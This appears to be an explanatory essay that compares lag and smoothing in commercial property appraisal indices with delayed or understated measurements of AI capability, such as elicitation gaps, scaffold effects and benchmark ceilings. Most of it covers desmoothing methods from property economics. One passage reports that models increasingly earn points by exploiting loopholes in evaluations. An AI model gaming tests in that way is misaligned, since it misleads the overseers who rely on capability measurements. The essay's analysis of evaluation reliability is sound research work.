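# Lagging and smoothed measurements of AI capability, and the risk of missing a jump

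## Appraisals, capability tests and what it means for a measurement to lag

A measurement lags when it changes later than the thing it measures. Economists have long studied this problem in commercial property, where many price indices are based on valuers' estimates and so tend to turn later, and swing less, than the market. People who track AI capabilities may have a similar problem, because a large gain can show up late, or only in part, in the test scores, human ratings and limited-budget trial runs they rely on.

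A recent example from property is city-centre offices in the United States, whose values fell sharply after interest rates began to rise in 2022. Valuers' estimates fell 43% from the peak to the middle of 2024, while sale prices fell 51%, according to *The Risks of Appraisal Uncertainties in Private Real Estate* (2024) by MSCI, which publishes both kinds of index. MSCI says some managers may own better buildings than the market average, but it suspects that slow valuations explain part of the difference.

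The AI example comes from *More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran one recent model on computer-security tasks under two limits on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the model had an 80% chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it had the same chance of finishing one that takes about four hours. Someone who saw only the result from the lower limit would have thought the model could handle tasks about a sixth as long as it managed with the higher one.

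If these two errors have the same structure, the methods economists use to undo appraisal lag might make capability tracking more timely. If they don't, borrowing those methods would lead to confident corrections of the wrong fault. Nobody seems to have worked out the comparison at length, so the shared structure is a hypothesis that needs testing. This matters for safety because the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that evidence on AI risks emerges slowly while the systems improve fast, and that testing before release could miss dangerous capabilities.

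### Why property indices use appraisals

Big buildings rarely sell. *How Accurate Are Commercial Real Estate Appraisals?* (Cannon and Cole, 2011) reports that the share of buildings sold each year from the main index of American institutional property ranged from 3.5% in 1984 and 1985 to 17.2% in 1998. Pension funds and other owners still need a value every quarter, so they use valuers' estimates. An appraisal index is a property index that combines those estimates instead of sale prices.

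Valuers work from recent sales of similar buildings, the income a building should earn, and the cost of replacing it. *Beyond the Three Approaches* (Fisher, 2026) describes how this evidence becomes outdated when a market turns. Sellers hold out for prices they remember and buyers won't pay them, so the sales that would reveal the new price level don't happen. Fisher estimates that this delays the American index by roughly two to four quarters. A careful valuer also moves only part of the way from the last estimate towards the new evidence. *Revisiting lead-lag relationships in commercial real estate property price indices* (Francke and Vlaming, 2026) points out that this is rational for one building, because nobody knows its exact current value, but that it delays and flattens the turns in an index.

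Markets for shares in listed property companies provide information faster than appraisals do, almost in real time, though the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) considers these markets too small and unrepresentative in many countries. Economists can still check whether an appraisal index lags by comparing it with a second series, which AI evaluators seldom have.

### Three ways to measure what a model can do

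A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. In CORE-Bench, for instance, a model must reproduce particular results from a published scientific paper using the paper's code and data.

In a human-rated evaluation, people supply the judgement. They may pick the better of two models' answers, grade written work, or take part in a trial that compares how well they do a job with and without a model's help. These evaluations take time to organise and publish. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies in five applied fields, lists publication timing, access to models and reporting practices among the factors that may make published claims differ from what well-equipped models can do.

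The remaining kind is a test whose result depends on how hard the testers tried. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do. They may let the model write and run programs, or have it produce several answers and keep the best. They may also put it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it act as an agent. The model chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

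These kinds overlap, as a case from late 2025 shows. The CORE-Bench team had used its own standard scaffold to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 42%. An outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, reran the same model with Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, and got 78%. He also found faults in the grading. The team then regraded eight tasks by hand and dropped one that could no longer be reproduced, which raised the same model's score to 95%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* declared the benchmark finished.

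That result doesn't show that large gaps are typical. Opus 4.1, an older model, scored almost ten points higher with the team's scaffold than with Claude Code. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, found no apparent improvement when it ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code instead of its default scaffolds. The CORE-Bench result may be due more to a poor match between one scaffold and one generation of models than to any general advantage of Claude Code, though the benchmark's team was unsure of the cause.

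### True capability, and why nobody can read it off

Which of the CORE-Bench scores was right depends on what a score is supposed to measure. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluators mostly treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means. A workable definition of true capability is the best performance a model can reach on a stated kind of task, under stated resources, when well elicited.

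At 2.5 million tokens, AISI's model may have been a 40-minute model, in which case the number was correct for that budget. A reader would be wrong to take it as a measure of what the model could do with a larger budget. AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of performance against compute instead of a single figure, and treats any score from a curve that is still rising as a lower bound.

A model's true capability is the best it can do across all the ways of using it, and testers try only some of them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a capability as a latent property that researchers infer from the pattern of successes across easier and harder tasks. Unless the model cheated or got lucky, a success shows that it can do the task. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a model can have an ability and not display it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability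 Evaluations* (2025) separates competence from performance for this reason.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) caution in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a flat curve can mean either a real limit or a test procedure that fails to bring the ability out. They gave models far larger compute budgets than usual on several benchmarks, and scores kept climbing on some of them. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, AISI reports that every model levelled off within its usual budget.

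Property appraisals are easier to check than estimates of AI capability. Nobody can observe the value of an unsold building, but most buildings eventually sell, at a price above or below the appraisal. No event in AI corresponds to a sale. Better elicitation can raise the lower bound on a model's true capability, but no comparable method sets an upper bound.

### Five errors, and one in the opposite direction

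Evaluators most need to catch a jump, which is a one-off rise in the level of capability, well above the usual step between models, whereas an acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate at which capability grows. The two are hard to tell apart while they are happening. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing, but AISI could not yet tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

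The table uses an invented series in which true capability starts at 20, jumps to 60 in period 4 and stays there. Each row below the first adds one kind of error.

| Reading in period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True capability | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Lag of two periods | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Smoothing (half new evidence, half last reading) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 58 | 59 |
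| Constant offset of −10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ceiling at 45 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Random noise | 23 | 15 | 21 | 55 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 54 |
| Upward bias of 15 from period 2 | 20 | 35 | 35 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Lag is a delay between a change in the true quantity and its appearance in the measurement. Smoothing spreads a sudden change over several later readings, so the series looks less volatile than the true quantity. Appraisal indices tend to have both, as the American property downturn illustrates. In 2022 listed property companies returned −25%, while privately held core property funds, which report appraised values, returned 7.5%, according to Cambridge Associates' *US Real Estate Faces Challenges But Opportunities Exist* (2023). The funds' quarterly return fell from 7.37% at the start of 2022 to −4.97% at the end, according to *Investor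 Contributions to Core Real Estate Funds Experience the Largest Decline* (2023) from NCREIF, which compiles the American appraisal indices. NCREIF's *Core real estate funds log another negative total return* (2024) reports that it was still negative, at −2.37%, in early 2024. Share prices are an imperfect benchmark, however, because they also move with the wider stock market. Nareit's *REITs underperformed broader markets in 2022* reports that the American market fell about 19% that year, so some of the listed companies' loss had little to do with the value of their buildings.

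An offset is a constant difference between the measured value and the true one. In the table, the jump still appears on time and at full size, so an offset does not affect an analyst who wants only the trend, but a regulator with a rule that applies at 55 would miss the crossing altogether. The elicitation gap, meaning true capability minus the performance that a given test brings out, would be an offset if it stayed the same from model to model. It did not in AISI's cyber tests, where the fitted trend across the past year's models was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. When the gap widens with each generation, the test understates growth in capability as well as its level.

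A ceiling is the highest value a test can register. The two April models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, which take a person up to 12 hours, so the estimates of how long a task they could handle had very wide upper error bars. Waiting does not fix this, because the test can't register higher values until someone writes harder tasks.

Noise is random error in either direction, and averaging reduces it. Cannon and Cole compared appraisals with the prices buildings sold for two quarters later and found that single appraisals were off by more than 12% on average. Across a portfolio, where high and low errors cancel, the error was still 4% to 5%. This remaining error followed the market, with appraisals too low in hot years and too high in cold ones, which indicates a lag rather than noise.

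Upward bias makes a reading higher than the true value. In the table, the bias begins in period 2, as if test answers had leaked into a model's training data, and the reading rises even though capability has not changed. Models can also earn points by exploiting loopholes in evaluations, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common. Correcting such a series for a supposed lag would push the estimate further from the true value.

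### What would make a capability measurement resemble an appraisal index

An appraisal index shows three patterns to test for in AI measurements: its changes are correlated over time, later readings of the same thing catch up with an earlier change, and it varies less than the thing being measured. Only the smoothed row in the table shows all three. A pure lag also catches up, but it shows the jump at full size. With a ceiling, the jump looks smaller and later readings never catch up.

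Haurin's *US commercial real estate indices* reports that between 1984 and 2001 the correlation between one year's price change and the next was 0.80 in the American appraisal index and 0.08 in an index based on sale prices. In AI, a high correlation is weaker evidence of smoothing, because real progress can come in runs and a true acceleration would produce a string of large gains even in a good measurement. Noise lowers the correlation, since a reading that is too high makes the next change look too small. With only a handful of models, noise could easily hide smoothing.

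Catching up is the most direct of the tests, because evaluators can retest an old model. The CORE-Bench episode is one example, though part of the gain came from repairing the grading. But the original measurement should be judged only against what could have been known at the time. Property analysts usually compared appraisals with revised sales indices, which drew on sales that had not yet happened at the date in question. When Francke and Vlaming used sales indices as they would have stood at the time, appraisals moved first in the American, British and Dutch office markets. They conclude that the traditional view of lagging appraisers "seems dated", though they still see notorious lags in Germany and Japan. The equivalent mistake in AI would be to blame a tester in January for missing a capability that a scaffold released in June brought out. The model's true capability was already higher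 in January, but no one could have measured it with the tools available then.

Haurin reports annual volatility of 5.2% for the appraisal index and 9.6% for the sales-based one. An index that also adjusts for how easily buildings sell has a volatility of 12.1%, so even in property, how much appraisals understate volatility depends on which series is treated as the truth. The same test in AI requires a second series of scores for the same models, obtained with better elicitation, on a scale where scores don't bunch up near 100%.

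The comparison with appraisals may well hold for one kind of AI measurement and fail for another. Valuers smooth their appraisals because they carry part of the last estimate into the next. A fresh benchmark run doesn't use the previous model's score, so any smoothing must have another source, perhaps testers who keep last year's scaffold and token budget for this year's model. A human trial that takes a year to publish is a year late, but its result need not be smoothed.

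## How property appraisals produce a smoothed and late index

Economists describe a valuer who carries over part of the last estimate with a one-line rule, known as partial adjustment:

A(t) = αV(t) + (1 − α)A(t − 1)

V(t) is the building's true value in period t, and A(t) is its appraised value in that period. The updating weight α is the share of the new appraisal that comes from current evidence, and the remaining share, 1 − α, comes from the last appraisal. A valuer with α = 1 ignores the last appraisal, and one with α near 0 barely changes it.

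Suppose α is 0.4, and a building's value drops from 100 to 80 and stays there. The first appraisal after the fall is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 100 = 92. The second starts from 92 and comes to 87.2, and the third is 84.3. Each appraisal closes 40% of the remaining gap, so the estimate never reaches 80, though after five appraisals it is within two points.

An owner who sees only the appraisals learns of an 8% loss when the true loss is 20%, and then sees further losses after the market has stopped falling. Hendershott and Kane (1992), in *Office Market Values During the Past Decade*, describe these late losses in American offices, where appraisals had to overstate the rate of decline once the market began to bottom out. They suggest that fund managers and valuers may have had an incentive to smooth price swings that could prove temporary.

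### What the rule does to returns

The same rule holds for changes in value, so each reported change is α times the true change plus (1 − α) times the previous reported change. (If V and A are logarithms, these changes are percentage returns.) With α = 0.4, 40% of a true change appears at once, 24% one period later, 14% the period after that, and so on. The average lag, weighting each delay by its share of the change, is (1 − α)/α, or 1.5 periods, which is four and a half months in a quarterly index.

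Two more results follow if true returns are uncorrelated, meaning that last period's return doesn't help predict this period's. Each reported return then consists of new information plus a fraction 1 − α of the previous reported return, so the correlation between successive reported returns is 1 − α, or 0.6 when α = 0.4. If true returns have variance σ² and reported returns have variance s², the rule implies s² = α²σ² + (1 − α)²s², which simplifies to s² = σ² × α/(2 − α). With α = 0.4, the reported variance is a quarter of the true variance, and the reported standard deviation is half the true one. Bond and Hwang (2005) point out in *Smoothing, Nonsynchronous Appraisal and Cross-Sectional Aggregation in Real Estate Price Indices* that the average return doesn't change.

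Real indices fit the rule less neatly. In Haurin's figures for 1984 to 2001, the American appraisal index has a correlation of 0.80, which implies an α of 0.2, but it is 54% as volatile as the sales-based index, which implies an α of about 0.45. Assuming that valuers update quarterly instead of yearly narrows the mismatch but doesn't remove it. Either the sales index is a poor stand-in for true value, or something besides valuers' caution is smoothing the appraisal index.

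### Why a careful valuer holds on to the last estimate

A sale price is an unreliable guide to what a building is worth because it comes from one buyer and one seller, who trade rarely and have different information. Quan and Quigley (1991), in *Price Formation and the Appraisal Function in Real Estate Markets*, therefore treat the price as a noisy signal from which the valuer must estimate the building's value. They show that smoothing is consistent with making this estimate optimally.

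Chen, Liang and colleagues (2009) model this process in *Appraisal Smoothing and Appraisers' Partial Adjustment Behavior*. In the model, true value follows a random walk, so each period's value is the last one plus an unpredictable change. A sale price is the true value plus a random error. The appraiser sets the new appraisal part of the way between the last appraisal and the new sale price.

How far a valuer should move from the last estimate toward a new sale price depends on the likely error in each. Suppose a typical sale price is off by 10%, and true values typically move by 5% a quarter. If the valuer has been updating in the best way for some time, last quarter's estimate was off by about 6%, and the market's movement since then raises that error to about 8%. The best combination weights each source by the inverse of its squared error, so the new price gets a weight of 8²/(8² + 10²),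 or 0.39. The new appraisal is again off by about 6%, whereas one based on the new price alone would be off by 10%.

In the long run, the best α satisfies α²/(1 − α) = (typical market change ÷ typical price error)². If price errors are as large as the market's typical quarterly change, α is 0.62, and if they are four times as large, it is 0.22. Geltner and Ling (2006), in *Considerations in the Design & Construction of Investment Real Estate Research Indices*, put price errors at one to four times the typical quarterly market change, so an α of 0.4 is reasonable for a competent valuer.

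A downturn has two opposing effects on α. Values move more, which should make valuers trust new evidence more, but sales are fewer and harder to interpret, which should make them trust it less. If the second effect is stronger, the lag is longest when owners most need a current value. British valuers also have a legal reason to wait. *Appraiser behaviour and appraisal smoothing* (Baum, Crosby and colleagues, 2002) reports that clients have challenged more valuations in court since the property recession of 1990, and that a valuer who can point to completed sales is easier to defend. In interviews with the heads of 11 valuation departments, the researchers found that some wanted hard evidence from sales before they changed a value, while others acted on softer signals.

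Some of the caution may be bias. In an experiment reported in *A Longitudinal Examination of the Appraisal Smoothing Hypothesis* (1998), valuers from Atlanta appraised a hypothetical apartment project in Phoenix. Eight months later they updated their figures for changes in the market and the property, while a separate group of Atlanta valuers appraised it for the first time under the new conditions. The first group adjusted too little. But the design can't fully separate bias from sensible caution, because only the first group had an earlier estimate to draw on.

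### Noise against lag in an index

The best weight to put on current data is higher for an index than for a single building. Averaging hundreds of appraisals removes most of the noise but leaves the lag, because all the valuers' estimates trail the market. Giaccotto and Clapp (1992), in *Appraisal‐Based Real Estate Returns under Alternative Market Regimes*, simulated various appraisal rules and concluded that valuers should put all the weight on current data if the aim is to estimate returns rather than values. They advise caution about this result where sale prices are very noisy.

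Geltner and Ling work out the trade-off in a simplified market of identical buildings. An estimate in their model is a plain average of recent sale prices. Going further back brings in more sales, which reduces the noise, but the older sales come from a market that has since moved. If the estimate uses n sales per period and goes back L periods, its expected squared error is

(price error)² ÷ [n(L + 1)] + (market change)² × (1² + 2² + … + L²) ÷ (L + 1)²

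The first term is noise and the second is lag. In the main example, a typical price error is 10% and the market typically moves 2.5% per period. A valuer who sees one comparable sale per period does best by averaging seven sales, from the current period and the previous six, which are three periods old on average. The table compares that appraisal with two kinds of index.

| Source of error | One appraisal | Index of 35 such appraisals | Index of 35 current sales |
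|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3.78% | 0.64% | 1.69% |
| Lag | 3.41% | 3.41% | 0 |
| Total | 5.09% | 3.47% | 1.69% |

(The errors combine by adding their squares.) The index of current sales is noisier than the appraisal index but has about half its total error. Geltner and Ling conclude that with two or three dozen sales per period, an index needs no old evidence. Someone who cares much more about noise than about delay may still prefer the appraisals.

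Real buildings are not identical, and many markets have too few sales. Francke and Vlaming consider an index that uses only current sales ideal but not feasible for commercial property. Their office data for 2024 contain 941 sales in the United States, 136 in Britain and 30 in the Netherlands. That is about 34 a quarter in Britain, which just meets Geltner and Ling's threshold, and fewer than eight in the Netherlands.

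### How far valuers actually move

Clayton, Geltner and Hamilton (2001), in *Smoothing in Commercial Property Valuations*, tested whether valuers use sale prices as the model predicts. Their data came from Canada between 1986 and 1996 and, according to Chen and colleagues, covered 202 reappraisals of 33 properties. They rejected the hypothesis of no lag. The lag varied with the quantity and quality of current sales evidence, as the rational model predicts, but it was also longer when valuers reappraised a property they had valued in the previous period. Clayton and colleagues recommend that fund managers rotate their valuers.

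Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in Taiwan, where property trusts must have their buildings reappraised every three months. Of 206 reappraisals, 136 left the value unchanged. In a regression on 94 appraisals, the valuers gave current market evidence a weight of 0.63, and they adjusted their valuations less when the evidence was noisier. The market rose for almost the whole period, so the result may not carry over to a downturn. Chen and colleagues also list weights of 0.69 and 0.87 from the Canadian study and 0.70 from the Atlanta experiment.

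These weights are too high to explain very sluggish indices. With α = 0.63, the formulas give an average lag of 0.6 of a period and a correlation of 0.37 between successive returns. But *Investors’ Behaviour and Price Discovery* (Marcato and Mushi, 2014) reports that existing methods for correcting indices put the carried-over share between 0.5 and 0.9, and that an index takes roughly four to eight quarters to catch up with the market.

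### Smoothing that comes from the index itself

Part of the difference comes from how an index combines appraisals. In the main American index, only some buildings get a new valuation each quarter, and the rest keep their old one. Suppose valuers reappraise one in four buildings each quarter and get every value right. A fall in true value from 100 to 80 then appears in the index as four equal quarterly steps.

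| Quarter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Every building reappraised each quarter, α = 0.4 | 100 | 92 | 87.2 | 84.3 | 82.6 | 81.6 |
| A quarter of the buildings reappraised each quarter, α = 1 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 80 |

The two indices have the same average lag, 1.5 quarters, and both show half the true volatility. However, the correlation between successive returns is 0.75 for the staggered index and 0.6 for the other, and only the staggered index catches up completely after a year. With a short and noisy series, an analyst could easily mistake one for the other. An index can therefore be smooth even if no appraiser looks at the previous figure, which may matter for AI scores too.

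Averaging over dates also smooths and delays the index, but more mildly. If valuers appraise the buildings on dates spread evenly through the quarter, and the index reports the average as the quarter's value, the index is half a quarter late. Even with perfect appraisals, its successive returns have a correlation of about 0.25, and its volatility is about 18% too low.

For a single building, irregular timing can have the opposite effect. The British monthly index accepts valuations made up to ten working days before the end of the month. If a building's valuation date shifts at random within such a window, some reported monthly returns cover more than a month and others less. In Bond and Hwang's model, this makes the returns more volatile and the correlation between neighbouring returns negative, whereas a constant delay has neither effect. Random timing can therefore hide some of the smoothing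 from an analyst who looks only at that correlation.

Bond and Hwang also consider differences between valuers, citing an earlier study of 30 British properties in which the carried-over share, α, ranged from 0.08 to 0.95. If half the appraisals in an index had an α of 0.9 and half an α of 0.1, 33% of a fall in value would still be missing from the index after four appraisals, nearly all of it from the slow half. If every valuer used the average α of 0.5, only 6% would be missing. The fast valuers finish adjusting almost at once, so the slow ones determine how the index behaves from then on.

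To test how badly this could mislead an analyst, Bond and Hwang simulated 1,000 properties with an average carried-over share of about 0.6. Fitting a standard model to the combined index gave an estimate of 0.83 when the properties were fairly similar and more than 0.95 when they differed widely. For two real indices, they then used a model that allows for a mixture of fast and slow appraisals. They estimated an average carried-over share of 0.57 for the American quarterly index and 0.86 for the British monthly one. These estimates are lower than the standard model's by at least 0.36 and 0.09 respectively.

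### The dispute over how large the effect is

Mixing fast and slow appraisals explains only part of the index's sluggishness. Bond, Hwang and Marcato (2006) tested this explanation in *An Analysis of Commercial Real Estate Returns*, using monthly appraisals of 2,394 British properties from 1987 to 2005. The average carried-over share for individual properties was 0.14 in a simple model and 0.43 in one that allowed for irregular timing, but for the index it was 0.89. In artificial indices built from the individual estimates, combining the properties raised the share by only 0.10 to 0.15.

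They offer two further explanations for this "smoothing puzzle". Short records bias the individual estimates downwards, and among properties with more than 150 months of data the median share was 0.83. The property market itself may also move slowly, because high trading costs stop investors from exploiting trends they can predict. In that case some of the correlation in the index is real, and removing all of it would overstate the market's volatility. Marcato and Mushi argue that shifts in the market's average growth rate make returns look correlated even if valuers are fully up to date. Once they allow for such shifts, they find much faster adjustment in the British index.

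Lai and Wang (1998), in *Appraisal Smoothing*, challenge the theory itself. They argue that the case for smoothing depends on restrictive assumptions, and that appraisal data can show a higher variance than true returns. This is plausible for a single building. Suppose true returns have a standard deviation of 5%, smoothing halves it to 2.5%, and each appraisal also contains an independent error of 6%. The measured return includes the errors from two successive appraisals, so its standard deviation rises to almost 9%. In an index of 400 such buildings, the errors nearly cancel and the standard deviation falls back to about 2.5%. Chen and colleagues report that Geltner made a similar point in reply, saying that Lai and Wang had not separated random errors in individual appraisals from the systematic error that carries through to the index. The errors that Cannon and Cole measured fit this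 distinction, since they shrank in a portfolio but did not disappear.

In *How Does Appraisal Smoothing Bias Real Estate Returns Measurement?*, Edelstein and Quan (2006) compared appraisals of commercial buildings with the corresponding sales to examine whether smoothing might cancel out. They accept that errors at individual properties may offset one another in aggregate, but in their data appraisals understated both the average return and the variance of returns. After correction, both were similar to those of shares. The partial-adjustment rule predicts the low variance but not the low average return, since it only delays gains. A short sample that ends while prices are rising could produce both, because the appraisals would not yet reflect the latest gains.

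The amount of smoothing also seems to change over time. Cho, Hwang and Lee (2014), in *The Dynamics of Appraisal Smoothing*, estimated it for the American index using models of what property returns should have been. They found little sign of smoothing from 1978 until the mid-1990s and a significant increase from then until the end of 2010, with an average close to zero over the whole period. This is hard to reconcile with the high correlation in Haurin's figures, most of which come from the years when Cho and colleagues found little smoothing, unless much of that correlation was in the market itself. They also found that smoothing increases with uncertainty, as one would expect from Quan and Quigley's model. Recovering true values from the index by running the rule backwards with a single α therefore requires assuming that α stayed constant throughout.

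## Methods for recovering true values from a smoothed index

If the partial-adjustment rule holds, an analyst who knows α can run it backwards. Let a(t) be the reported change in an appraisal index and r(t) the true change in value. The rule is then a(t) = αr(t) + (1 − α)a(t − 1), and rearranging it gives

r(t) = [a(t) − (1 − α)a(t − 1)] ÷ α

Economists call recovering true values from a smoothed index "desmoothing". The formula, a reverse filter, subtracts what valuers carried over from the last period and scales up what remains.

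In the example of a building whose value drops from 100 to 80, with α = 0.4, the reported changes are −8, −4.8 and −2.9. The first true change is −8 ÷ 0.4, or −20. The second is (−4.8 + 0.6 × 8) ÷ 0.4, which is 0, and so is every change after it. The analyst can recover the full loss from the first appraisal after the fall, because the first reported change is 40% of the true one.

### What a wrong α does

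An analyst who takes α to be 0.3 instead of 0.4 gets −26.7 for the first change, followed by rebounds of 2.7 and 1.6 that never happened. The errors cancel in the long run and the recovered value ends up at 80, but it first drops to 73.3, so anyone following it would think the market had crashed and was now recovering. If the assumed α is too high, the recovered series falls too little at first and keeps falling afterwards, so some of the lag remains. The table shows both cases for an index whose true α is 0.4.

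| Assumed α | First change | Second change | Third change | Recovered volatility ÷ index volatility | Noise multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −40.0 | +8.0 | +4.8 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | −26.7 | +2.7 | +1.6 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | −16.0 | −1.6 | −1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | −13.3 | −2.7 | −1.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The volatility column uses a formula from Lizieri, Satchell and Wongwachara (2010), in *Unsmoothing Real Estate Returns*. If reported changes have variance s² and successive ones have a correlation of ρ (0.6 in the table), the recovered variance is

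s² × [1 − 2(1 − α)ρ + (1 − α)²] ÷ α²

The estimated volatility always rises as the assumed α falls, and it rises faster at low values of α. If the true α is 0.4, assuming 0.5 lowers the estimate by a fifth, and assuming 0.2 doubles it.

The last column applies to independent errors in the index readings. With α = 0.4, the recovered value is 2.5 times the current reading minus 1.5 times the last one. If each reading has an independent error of typical size 1, the recovered value's is √(2.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.9. A single reading that is one point too high makes that period's recovered value 2.5 points too high and the next one 1.5 points too low. The amplification matters little for an index of 400 buildings, where independent appraisal errors of 6% average out to 0.3% and the filter raises that to 0.9%. For one building, the same filter would raise a 6% error to more than 17%.

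The filter amplifies only the errors that the next appraisal does not carry over. If an odd sale price misleads the valuers, the error enters the appraisal with the rest of the current evidence, so the smoothing rule shrinks it and the filter only restores it to its original size.

### Choosing α

The oldest way to choose α is to assume that true returns are unpredictable, so any correlation between successive reported returns must come from smoothing. That correlation is then 1 − α, so the analyst can estimate α directly from the index. *Robust Desmoothed Real Estate Returns* (Delfim and Hoesli, 2020) traces this method to Blundell and Ward in 1987. Fisher, Geltner and Webb extended it in 1994 to indices whose returns depend on several past periods.

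In British data, the estimate of α depends heavily on the reporting interval. *Index Smoothing and the Volatility of UK Commercial Property* (Key and Marcato, 2007), a study for the Investment Property Forum, an industry body, reports a correlation between successive returns of 0.28 for annual data from 1971 to 2005 and 0.85 for quarterly data from 1987. These correlations imply an α of 0.72 for annual data and 0.15 for quarterly data. Some difference is to be expected, since valuers have more new evidence after a year than after three months.

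The assumption of unpredictable returns is doubtful for property, because trading costs are high and prices adjust slowly. Suppose α is really 0.4, but true returns have a correlation of 0.2 between one period and the next. The correlation in the index is then 0.71 instead of 0.6, so the analyst concludes that α is 0.29. This modest momentum in true returns is enough to cause the false crash and rebound in the table's second row.

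Fisher, Geltner and Webb also proposed choosing the α that gives property an assumed volatility, for example half that of the stock market. This method can't be used to find out how volatile property is, because the analyst has to assume that first.

*Estimating Market Values from Appraised Values without Assuming an Efficient Market* (Geltner, 1993) models how appraisers and index compilers work, including the smoothing of individual valuations, the averaging of appraisals from different dates and the seasonal pattern of reappraisals. This removes the need to assume an efficient market, in which past returns don't help predict future returns. The market's returns can follow any pattern, and the correction preserves real momentum.

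However, α must now come from outside the index. Delfim and Hoesli mention a textbook rule that sets α from the time appraisals take to catch up with prices. For example, if valuers run a year behind, the formula for the average lag gives an α of 0.5 in annual data and 0.2 in quarterly data. Studies of individual valuers also provide estimates of α, but these may not suit an index because the slowest valuers dominate its later movements.

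Analysts can also try to estimate α and the market's momentum together. Lizieri and colleagues describe the usual procedure. The analyst guesses the momentum, uses the guess to estimate α from the index, desmooths the index with that α, and measures the momentum in the result. The analyst then replaces the guess with this measurement and repeats the cycle until the estimates converge.

These methods can give the wrong answer. If valuers carry over 60% of the last change and true returns have a correlation of 0.2 from one period to the next, the index has the same pattern of correlations as if valuers carried over 20% and true returns had a correlation of 0.6. No amount of index data can distinguish the two cases without a further assumption. Lizieri and colleagues say their own method, which allows the market to behave differently in good and bad times, solves this problem.

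### When the lag has a different shape

The reverse filter also gives wrong values if the index doesn't follow the partial-adjustment rule. In the staggered index, where accurate valuers reappraise one-fourth of the buildings each quarter, the fall from 100 to 80 appears as four falls of 5. The reverse filter for α = 0.4 turns these into a fall of 12.5, three falls of 5 and then a rise of 7.5.

Getmansky, Lo and Makarov devised a more flexible model in 2004 for hedge funds, many of which hold assets that rarely trade. As Couts, Gonçalves and Rossi explain in *Unsmoothing Returns of Illiquid Funds* (2024), the model treats the reported return as a weighted average of the true returns in the current period and a fixed number of earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, so all the news eventually gets into the reported value, but they don't have to shrink at a constant rate. Analysts estimate them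 from the correlations in the reported returns, again assuming that true returns are unpredictable.

With four equal weights, this model recovers the fall of 20 in the staggered index exactly, but it is sensitive to errors in the reported changes. If one reported change is a point too high, the recovered series jumps by 4 points, drops by 4 in the next quarter, and repeats this pair of errors every year after that.

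Delfim and Hoesli fitted the model to the American appraisal index for 1984 to 2018 and got weights of 41%, 35% and 25% for the current quarter and the two before it. The recovered returns had a quarterly standard deviation of 3.26%, compared with 2.07% in the appraisal index and 4.32% in an index of sale prices. The correction therefore seems to have removed only part of the smoothing. Bond and Hwang use a long-memory model, in which the influence of an old change fades even more slowly. Their model has separate parameters for smoothing and for differences in appraisal dates.

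Correcting each series separately can leave the movements that the series have in common still smoothed, as Couts and colleagues found in data on 5,069 hedge funds. Among funds that trade on price differences between related assets, standard desmoothing cut the average correlation between one month's return and the next from 0.29 to 0.02. But when they averaged the returns across these funds, the correlation fell only from 0.51 before correction to 0.27 after.

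Couts and colleagues' explanation is that fund managers receive separate evidence about the whole market and about their own assets. If the market evidence is noisier, managers respond to it more slowly, and a single set of weights for each fund does not capture the difference. The researchers therefore desmooth the group's average return first. They then desmooth each fund's departure from that average, allowing for the group's current and past movements, and add the two parts together. This reduced the correlation in the group's average to 0.01.

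Before correction with the three-step method, private property funds' returns rose by only 0.07% for each 1% rise in the listed property market. After correction, they rose by 0.34%. The annual return that market risk could not explain fell from 4.3% to 1.6%, so much of the funds' apparent outperformance came from smoothing. To check that the method doesn't find smoothing everywhere, Couts and colleagues also applied it to hedge funds with easily traded assets, which should need little correction. It made little difference to those funds' measured performance.

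### Crashes and extreme values

Standard desmoothing treats calm and turbulent periods alike. Lizieri and colleagues show that if true returns switch between two patterns of behaviour, or regimes, an analyst who fits only one will underestimate the returns' variance, even with a large sample. They propose a threshold model, in which the parameters change when an outside variable, such as the return on shares, crosses a threshold. They try many values for the threshold and keep the one that fits best. In the fullest version, both the market's momentum and the valuers' updating weight can change.

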